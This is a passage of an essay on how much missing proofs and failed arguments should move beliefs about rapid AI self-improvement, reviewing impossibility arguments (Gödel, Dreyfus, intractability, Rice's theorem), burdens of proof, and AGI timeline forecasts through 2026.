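A missing proof is strong evidence when d is close to 1, as it is for claims that a computer can check case by case in a few seconds. For most interesting claims d is much lower, even when mathematicians can state them exactly. Fermat's Last Theorem is the impossibility claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down in about 1637, and nobody proved it until the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is also an impossibility claim. It rules out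 zeros of a certain function off one line, apart from a well-understood set. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

For 167 years, anyone could have said that nobody had shown a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis to be impossible, though many able people had tried. They lacked the methods that a proof needed, so they would probably have failed whether the hypothesis was true or false. As with the hiker's search for tracks, a failed attempt at a proof counts against a claim only to the extent that the attempt would have been likely to succeed if the claim were true.

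AI may make the absence of a proof more informative. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude worked largely on its own to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems to do so. As such tools improve, a precise impossibility claim that stays unproved will look more doubtful than it would have a few years ago. But this applies only to claims stated precisely enough to prove, and nobody has yet stated "rapid self-improvement is impossible" that precisely.

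If d for that claim is 5%, someone who thinks the process is 90% likely to be possible should move to about 90.5%. Ana and Ben both began at 90% and put the probability of harm at 0.9%. Even a proof that the process is possible would raise that figure only to 1%, because the rest of their doubt is about when it will happen and what it will do. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly objects that showing that a radical capability has not been ruled out is not enough to support a forecast of it.

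### Gödel's theorem and human insight

Several writers have tried to prove that human-level AI is impossible. They usually start from a true result, but generally go wrong when they argue that it applies to the machines people build.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic is incomplete. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules, and it is consistent if it never produces a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system." If the system is consistent, the formula is true but the system cannot prove it. He also proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

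The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that there are formulas which the system cannot prove "but which we can see to be true" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025). Because a computer that does mathematics works like a formal system, Lucas concluded that for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, a person can see a truth that the machine cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended and extended the argument. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restates its central step as the claim that no such system can prove its own consistency, but insightful people can often tell that it is consistent.

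That step is weak because Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and an ordinary system of arithmetic can prove that much about itself. To do better than the machine, a person must also know that the machine's system is consistent. This may be easy to believe of a few simple axioms, but nobody could tell by looking at a program complicated enough to do everything a mathematician does. People also cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a core objection in a line of criticism going back to Alan Turing in 1950.

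*Provability of Consistency* (2026) raises a different objection to the argument. It holds that the formula Gödel used to express consistency is stronger than consistency itself, and that a standard system of arithmetic can verify that its own derivations are free of contradiction. Readers who reject that account of consistency can still use the objection about knowing one's own soundness.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes a conclusion that people sometimes draw from Gödel, that machines can contribute nothing important to deep mathematics. It does not refute the stricter argument of Lucas and Penrose. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, and independent mathematicians ran its 17 million lines through several checkers. Lean is a formal system, so the hypothesis is not among the truths that Lean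 cannot prove.

A person and a machine both contributed to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A follower of Penrose could add that a proof is not the same as understanding. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

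Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about mathematicians, their argument would not rule out rapid self-improvement unless AI research depends on recognising truths that no formal system can prove, and it is hard to think of a step that does.

### Know-how and complex systems

When the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, AI researchers mostly wrote explicit rules for computers to follow. Dreyfus argued, without offering a theorem, that people rely on bodily skill and a background sense of what matters, and that nobody can write these down as rules. For example, a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how.

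He was largely right about the programs of his day. But his conclusion about computers in general depended on the premise that a computer can do only what somebody has put into rules, and systems that learn from examples have made that premise untenable. Nobody wrote the rules by which a language model produces fluent prose. Its success does not show that a machine could learn every skill from examples, least of all skills that need a body.

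Landgrebe and Smith make a related point about practical intelligence, which they describe as working below the level of consciousness. They say machines can never have it, because nobody could ever supply the relevant training data. Recordings of people and robots handling objects are at least a candidate for such data, so Landgrebe and Smith would need to say what these recordings necessarily leave out.

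Their main argument is more mathematical, and depends on whether a process is ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a game multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round. Someone who knew only the average over all players would wrongly expect her money to grow.

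The usual guarantees in machine learning apply only if a system meets the same mix of cases in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life has no such fixed mix, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing. High scores in training and testing therefore don't guarantee good performance later. They conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

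The mathematics supports the part about guarantees, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system may work well without a guarantee that it will. "Nobody can prove that it will cope, so it won't" is another argument from ignorance. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain responds adequately to such processes without preparation. Since they think the brain is purely physical, they accept that one physical system can do this, although nobody had a mathematical model of it. They could answer that engineers, unlike evolution, need a model of whatever they build. But chess programs show that engineers don't need a model of the brain to match what it does.

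Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case when they discount test scores. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that several companies' models had been trained on some of the answers. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a bad test does not prove that an ability is missing. But they predict that, when tested on new material, machines will fail to handle sequences of text that were not in their training data.

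Landgrebe and Smith dated their paper six weeks before Alpöge's announcement. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to see in training, so leaked answers cannot explain this success. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that mathematics follows explicit rules, so it is not one of the complex systems they had in mind, and that a person guided the work. That reply defends their view of open-ended social life, but their prediction about unfamiliar material is too broad as stated.

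AI research lies somewhere in between. Training runs produce scores that anyone can compare, but someone has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at that.

### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more formal attempt in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation and that human-like AI is therefore possible in principle, but they note, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that flying pigs are too. They claim to prove that making human-like AI by machine learning is intractable.

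A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps is impractical for all but the smallest problems, even on the fastest computers.

The proof has four steps:

1. **Ingenia's task.** An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw perfect samples from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them. Using any learning method, present or future, the engineer must find a program of limited length that picks human-like behaviour a little more often than chance.
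2. **A problem known to be hard.** In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver sees strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that no tractable method can do this.
3. **The reduction.** Suppose that a tractable method for Ingenia's task existed. Give it the bit strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best one clearly beats chance, the answer is "perfect". Otherwise it is "chance".
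4. **The contradiction.** That procedure would be a tractable method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is none. So no tractable method for Ingenia's task exists either.

The condition in the first step is, in symbols,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in that situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If people might do any of 5 things out of 100, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Training doesn't have to produce a program that meets this standard every time, as long as the chance that it does isn't negligible.

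Because the standard is so low, van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions. They say that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad capacity such as language or reasoning. They call systems that seem to do so "decoys".

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the flaw, which he explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). D changes meaning between the first step and the third. In the first step, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and the full proof in the appendix assumes a method that works "regardless of the distribution". The third step fails if a method learns human behaviour well but does very badly on arbitrary bit strings, which is possible.

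Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no tractable method can learn from *every* such distribution, but they needed to prove that no tractable method can learn from the human one. The first result does not imply the second, because each method could fail on a different distribution. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia make the same point about a related theorem. For any learning method and any amount of data, there is some distribution on which the method fails, but *which* one depends on both the method and the amount of data.

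Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to other tasks. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so it would also show that learning to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable. But a neural network learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even show that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

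Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains the hard cases, since people with pen and paper can carry out very complicated procedures. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include what they write on the paper, learning may become much easier. If the data leave it out, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. He adds that real learning methods have built-in tendencies that suit some kinds of data, and a repaired proof would have to show that no such tendency suits human behaviour. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that all talk of general learning assumes some structured range of tasks. This applies to people too, so the lack of a universal learner does not put machines at a disadvantage to them.

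The theorem has two further limits as a basis for forecasts. Intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger, not how much work a problem of a given size takes, so on its own it cannot support a claim about the next few decades. It also depends on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe and which means roughly that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

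Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the assumption against the sceptics. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could tractably do that, then either P = NP or something extremely improbable happened on Earth. This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks that no physical process can produce human-level language. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, and evolution did not make people that way.

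Guerzhoy says that he has not proved that human-like AI is achievable. Someone who lowered their estimate of its likelihood because of the theorem should return to their earlier estimate, but has little reason to go higher. He thinks any impossibility proof of this sort faces serious obstacles, including the lack of an exact definition of "human-like", so an attempt would probably have failed even if human-like AI were impossible. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence that human-like AI is achievable.

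The Riemann proof does not contradict the theorem, since finding new mathematics is a different task from imitating people. But rapid self-improvement requires AI systems that are good at AI research, which is also a different task from imitating people, and a decoy that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might be very useful to an AI company. The proof also shows that particular cases of a problem can be solved even when the general problem cannot. No algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, yet mathematicians, and now AI systems, still prove particular statements.

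### Rice's theorem and the verification of AI

People who worry about AI risk also make impossibility claims. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many of them and marks which have proofs. Some entries have large qualifications. For example, the survey marks the uncontrollability of AI as proved "under degenerate conditions".

One of the most common claims is that nobody can verify how an AI system will behave, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

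No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it would ever send a certain dangerous command. Suppose a checker could. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its outputs blocked and then sends the command. The new program sends the command exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program will ever finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

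The theorem is sound and applies to AI systems. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use it to show that no procedure can decide for every AI model whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a stated standard. But they also say that developers could build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and they recommend this over trying to check a finished model of unknown design.

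Software engineers have long worked around Rice's theorem by proving properties of particular programs. No algorithm can decide, for every possible compiler, whether it translates programs correctly. Yet *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a realistic compiler for the programming language C, whose developers proved it correct with the help of a computer. They only had to prove this for one compiler, which they wrote with the proof in mind. CompCert also accepts C programs whose behaviour nobody can predict, so a program can handle a very wide range of inputs and still have provable properties.

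Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a bolder version of the claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, but he is concerned with systems that rewrite themselves, as in rapid self-improvement. He proves that no algorithm can determine, in every case, whether a safety property will survive the next change, and he concludes that better engineering could not deliver verifiably safe AGI.

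Gumbau Mezquita's theorem also leaves particular cases open. A developer could build a system that changes itself only when given a proof that the change preserves the safety property, and a simple program could check each proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions and counts them as sacrifices. In his terms, a system whose safety anyone can certify permanently is narrow rather than general, so his conclusion is partly a matter of definition. A system limited to provable changes might improve more slowly, but he would need a separate argument to show that it could not do AI research or most of the other things people want from AGI.

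Verifying current AI systems is very hard for other reasons. The developers of CompCert could state exactly what a correct translation is, but nobody has an exact definition of safe behaviour for a system that talks to the public about any subject. Even with a definition and a finite system, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, the checking may in the worst case take impossibly long. Better methods or simpler designs could reduce both problems. Yampolskiy doubts that any developer could ever prove an AI system safe. He may turn out to be right, but that depends on what such methods and designs can achieve, which Rice's theorem does not settle.

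## How improbable a radical capability is before the evidence is in

Failed tests and missing proofs often change a probability only slightly, so people who disagree about rapid self-improvement may have started from different priors. Those who start with a low prior often cite the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. How much the maxim supports their view depends on how low the prior should be. People have tried to estimate that from the history of research, economic growth and AI.

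### Hume, Truzzi and Sagan

Carl Sagan used the maxim on television in December 1980. *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, an essay on its history, traces the wording to the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who wrote in 1978 that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof". Much earlier, the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace said that the more extraordinary a fact is, the stronger the support it needs, and the philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence".

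In probability terms, an extraordinary claim has a low prior and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. Raising it to 50% takes evidence that is 999 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and raising it to 95% takes a ratio of about 19,000. Evidence with a ratio of 100 would raise a claim from 50% to 99%, but it raises this one only to about 9%. Out of 1,000 such claims, one is true and shows the evidence, but about ten of the 999 false ones show it too.

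Ordinary evidence can be enough to establish an improbable claim. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, have a combined ratio of 1,000. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with ten million tickets, readers rightly believe it, even though that number had only one chance in ten million of being drawn. Newspapers make misprints, but a misprint would hardly ever produce that particular number.

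Acting on a claim can require far less evidence. If a disaster has a 0.1% probability, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to 0.2%, the break-even point for the cheaper precaution in the earlier example.

Truzzi came to think that his fellow sceptics were misusing the maxim. He wrote in 1987 that a true sceptic stays agnostic and treats an extraordinary claim as "not proved rather than disproved", and that a critic who offers a rival explanation takes on a burden of proof too. The essay accepts his point about critics but rejects agnosticism as a general rule, because neutrality makes no sense when one hypothesis starts out far more probable than the other. Suspending judgment is the best anyone can do on a question such as whether the number of stars visible from Rome tonight is even, where neither answer starts out more probable.

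A 2004 incident in Mexico supports Truzzi's point about critics. The crew of a military aircraft photographed strange lights near Campeche, and various experts confidently blamed meteor fragments, electrical flares, plasma and weather balloons. An investigator, Robert Sheaffer, later found that the lights were flames from oil wells. The experts were right to doubt that the lights were alien spacecraft, but their own explanations were wrong. Similarly, someone who assigns a low prior to rapid self-improvement still needs evidence about particular obstacles before saying what will stop it.

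### Thorstad's five reasons

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues against a strong version of rapid self-improvement, in which the general intelligence of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

The growth rate matters a great deal. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes 20. Most advocates have in mind faster, hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

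Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim, by which he means one with a low prior. He therefore thinks a forecast needs more support than the fact that nobody has ruled such growth out, or that it is physically possible and a few considerations suggest it. But he gives no figure for the prior, and without one nobody can say how much evidence would be enough.

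His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law, but they needed huge increases in money and staff to do it, because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, regardless of who is working on it.

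The other three reasons concern limits. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast, so one bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement. Energy, capital and the size of atoms also restrict what engineers can build. Finally, performance tends to rise much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have brought linear gains in performance.

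These reasons overlap. If the growth claim has a low prior because ideas get harder to find, then the falling productivity of drug research is already reflected in that prior and should not lower the claim's probability again.

They also count most heavily against the most dramatic forecasts. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. AI systems might make AI research five times faster for three years and then run out of easy improvements. Those three years could do a lot of good or harm, even though the systems would be nowhere near as far above people as people are above mice, to use Thorstad's comparison.

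### Chalmers, Bostrom and the missing evidence

Thorstad then examines two opposing arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he points out that Alan Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person was enough for him to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

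Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

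rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose the system does the work itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is kI² for some constant k. Starting from I₀, intelligence after time t is then

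I(t) = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t)

which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kI₀). The explosion therefore depends on the assumption that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter.

Bostrom supports that assumption with Moore's law. If a system's capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant human effort, the effort needed for each unit of improvement would have fallen in inverse proportion to its capacity. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, given the eighteenfold fall in productivity, and that capacity is not intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough. That is possible, but Thorstad points out that the suggestion restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

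I find nothing in either argument that would support an explosion on its own. 

 

When an argument for a claim fails, the claim's probability returns to its prior. Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion therefore has to rest on his five reasons, and critics have disputed two of them.

### Acceleration with diminishing returns

Improvements can speed up even while each one gets harder to find, as long as the capacity to do research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of AI systems' ability takes 12 months. Each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but every doubling also lets the systems do twice as much research per month. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and the third takes 6.75. If each doubling instead needed three times as much research as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27.

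Both cases have diminishing returns, but only one slows down. The drug and chip figures therefore do not settle the question by themselves, because the products of those industries did not work as researchers.

Thorstad can accept this, since he presents diminishing returns as a reason to demand a strong argument, not as a proof. The pattern in the example also can't continue forever, because its intervals add up to 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months and ability would become infinite after four years. The physical limits he raises guarantee that the pattern would break before then, but it is an open question whether it would break after two doublings or after twenty.

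A shortage of chips might stop runaway software progress early. Researchers test ideas by training models, and twice as many AI researchers sharing the same chips may not get twice as much done. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on computing power drives the improvement of algorithms. This assumption rules out a runaway process based on better software alone, so the model shows what a chip bottleneck would imply but is not evidence that one exists.

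Critics also deny that accelerating growth is extraordinary. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) grants that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, but he argues that this steady period is an exception because growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history. He cites a projection of the long-run trend in which growth becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065.

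The projection deserves only a little weight. Its author warns that the model does not fit events as sudden as the industrial revolution and that readers should take its forecast loosely. An earlier model of the same mathematical kind, published in 1960, implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population did grow that way for a while, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. An economic boom also need not involve machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Still, the long-run record shows that growth has sped up before, so the claim that it never has is not a good reason for a very low prior.

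### Recent measurements

Researchers can now measure some of what Thorstad had to infer from other industries, such as algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale and estimates gains of about sixfold a year. An older estimate for 2012 to 2023 was about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, but it measures how much less computing power later models need to match earlier ones, so a few inefficient early models can inflate the figure.

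The choice of baseline can matter even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes, a new network design and a better balance between model size and data, account for most of the gains at 2023 levels of computing power. Both help large models more than small ones. The same series of models can therefore show exponential progress when compared with one older algorithm and no progress when compared with another. If most gains appear only at large scale, progress also depends on continued spending on chips, which supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

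Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in model capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. So better models have not required ever larger training runs. But he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that it may now limit the experiments that lead to a model more than the final training run.

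These figures don't show whether ideas are getting harder to find, because that depends on how much effort each gain took. Chips, for example, improved steadily for decades while research productivity fell sharply.

The most direct evidence on rapid self-improvement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had not expected an acceleration this large and saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

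The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an acceleration of about 90% in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length.

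Even with these doubts, the claim that AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems is no longer extraordinary. It is still disputed whether each improvement will speed up the next and make the process much faster. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Thorstad's answer to Chalmers applies here too, because one doubling of the pace is a single data point and does not show how long the acceleration will last.

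### Karnofsky's lighter burden

In 2021, when there was much less direct evidence, Karnofsky asked how heavy a burden of proof a forecaster of radical AI should bear. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had funded several of the studies he relied on. He estimated the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating scientific research. He put it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

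Holden Karnofsky put the chance that ours is the most important century at 15% to 30%. He agreed that "that's too wild" is a reasonable first reaction, and tried to quantify it. One way is to assume that humanity's past and future together contain between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, which makes the prior probability that any one of them is the most important between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

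Karnofsky replied that centuries are not interchangeable. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined, and computers are younger than many living people. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admitted that this still left a gap. To get from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30%, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430.

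Karnofsky's other starting points imply a lower burden of proof. He thought that long-run economic history made explosive growth this century fairly plausible, and that the record of overhyped AI was less damning than people remember, since the boldest forecasts came mostly between 1956 and 1973. In an email published by Marginal Revolution in 2022 as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, he described such arguments as "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". He meant them to justify considering more detailed forecasts, not to replace them.

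Karnofsky also distrusts any habit of thought that would lead people living in the most important century to deny it. But a rule strict enough to reject nearly all false claims of this sort will also reject the rare true one. His objection is about how harmful that mistake would be, which is a reason to prepare for the possibility but not to think it more probable.

### Sixty-four years without success

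One of Karnofsky's starting points came from his colleague Tom Davidson. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI and that they had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as any person. Such an AI could do AI research, so his figures are a rough guide to when rapid self-improvement could begin, though not to how fast it would go.

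Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before dividing successes by attempts, so that something nobody has invented yet doesn't get a probability of zero. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance within the next 16 years.

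But the same rule would have told the researchers of 1956 that they had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, and a 91% chance in their first ten. Ambitious projects almost never go like that. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/N, as if the record had begun with one success and N − 1 failures. After n real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

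1 / (N + n)

With N = 300 and n = 64, that is 1/364. The chance of failing in that year is 363/364, in the year after it 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 in the sixteenth year. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of at least one success by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4.2%.

The 64 years of failure had little effect on this result, lowering the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expects a project to take centuries should not be surprised that it is unfinished after 64 years. Davidson concludes that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

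His central figure was 8% rather than 4%, because calendar years are a poor measure of effort. In two other versions of the calculation, each trial was a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to train the largest system. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, which packed many more trials into the same 16 years and raised the central estimate to 8% and 15%. He gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI will never be built. The weighted average is

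0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% ≈ 8%

He then adjusted the weights for the failures so far and for a possible later start to serious research, which hardly changed the total. He chose the weights by intuition, and other choices he found plausible gave totals from 1% to 18%.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

Davidson's calculation is now out of date because he left out all evidence about how close AI had come to AGI, and by 2026 there was a great deal. If 2026 ends without AGI, his calendar rule will give a 10/379 chance, or 2.6%, that it arrives in the ten years to the end of 2036. The chance the rule gives for the coming year will keep falling until someone builds AGI, whatever AI systems learn to do in the meantime.

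Forecasters who look at the technology give much higher probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

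Davidson's central estimate for 2100 was 20%. Moving from there to 80% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. Part of the difference between Davidson's estimate and the survey figures comes from the definitions, because the survey's AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on most tasks and may cost up to five times as much as a person. The survey figures are closer to what Karnofsky said in 2021, but that doesn't show he was right, since both are forecasts.

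The panel may also have been too cautious about the near term. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. All of these answers came months before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

### Choosing a reference class

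A reference class is a set of cases that someone treats as similar to the one in question, so that the frequency of an outcome in the set can serve as a prior. Thorstad compares self-improving AI with drug discovery and chip design, while Karnofsky compares it with the long history of economic growth. Davidson used four classes and called all the resulting arguments fairly weak. This table shows the probability of AGI by 2036 that his calendar rule gives for each class, as of the end of 2020.

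| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (1/50 if optimistic) | 4.2% (12%) |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6.4% |

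AGI belongs to the first three classes and arguably resembles the fourth, so facts about AGI don't determine which class is the right one. People who choose very different classes may take a long time to agree, even if they see the same evidence. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 9%, and one of 20% to about 96%.

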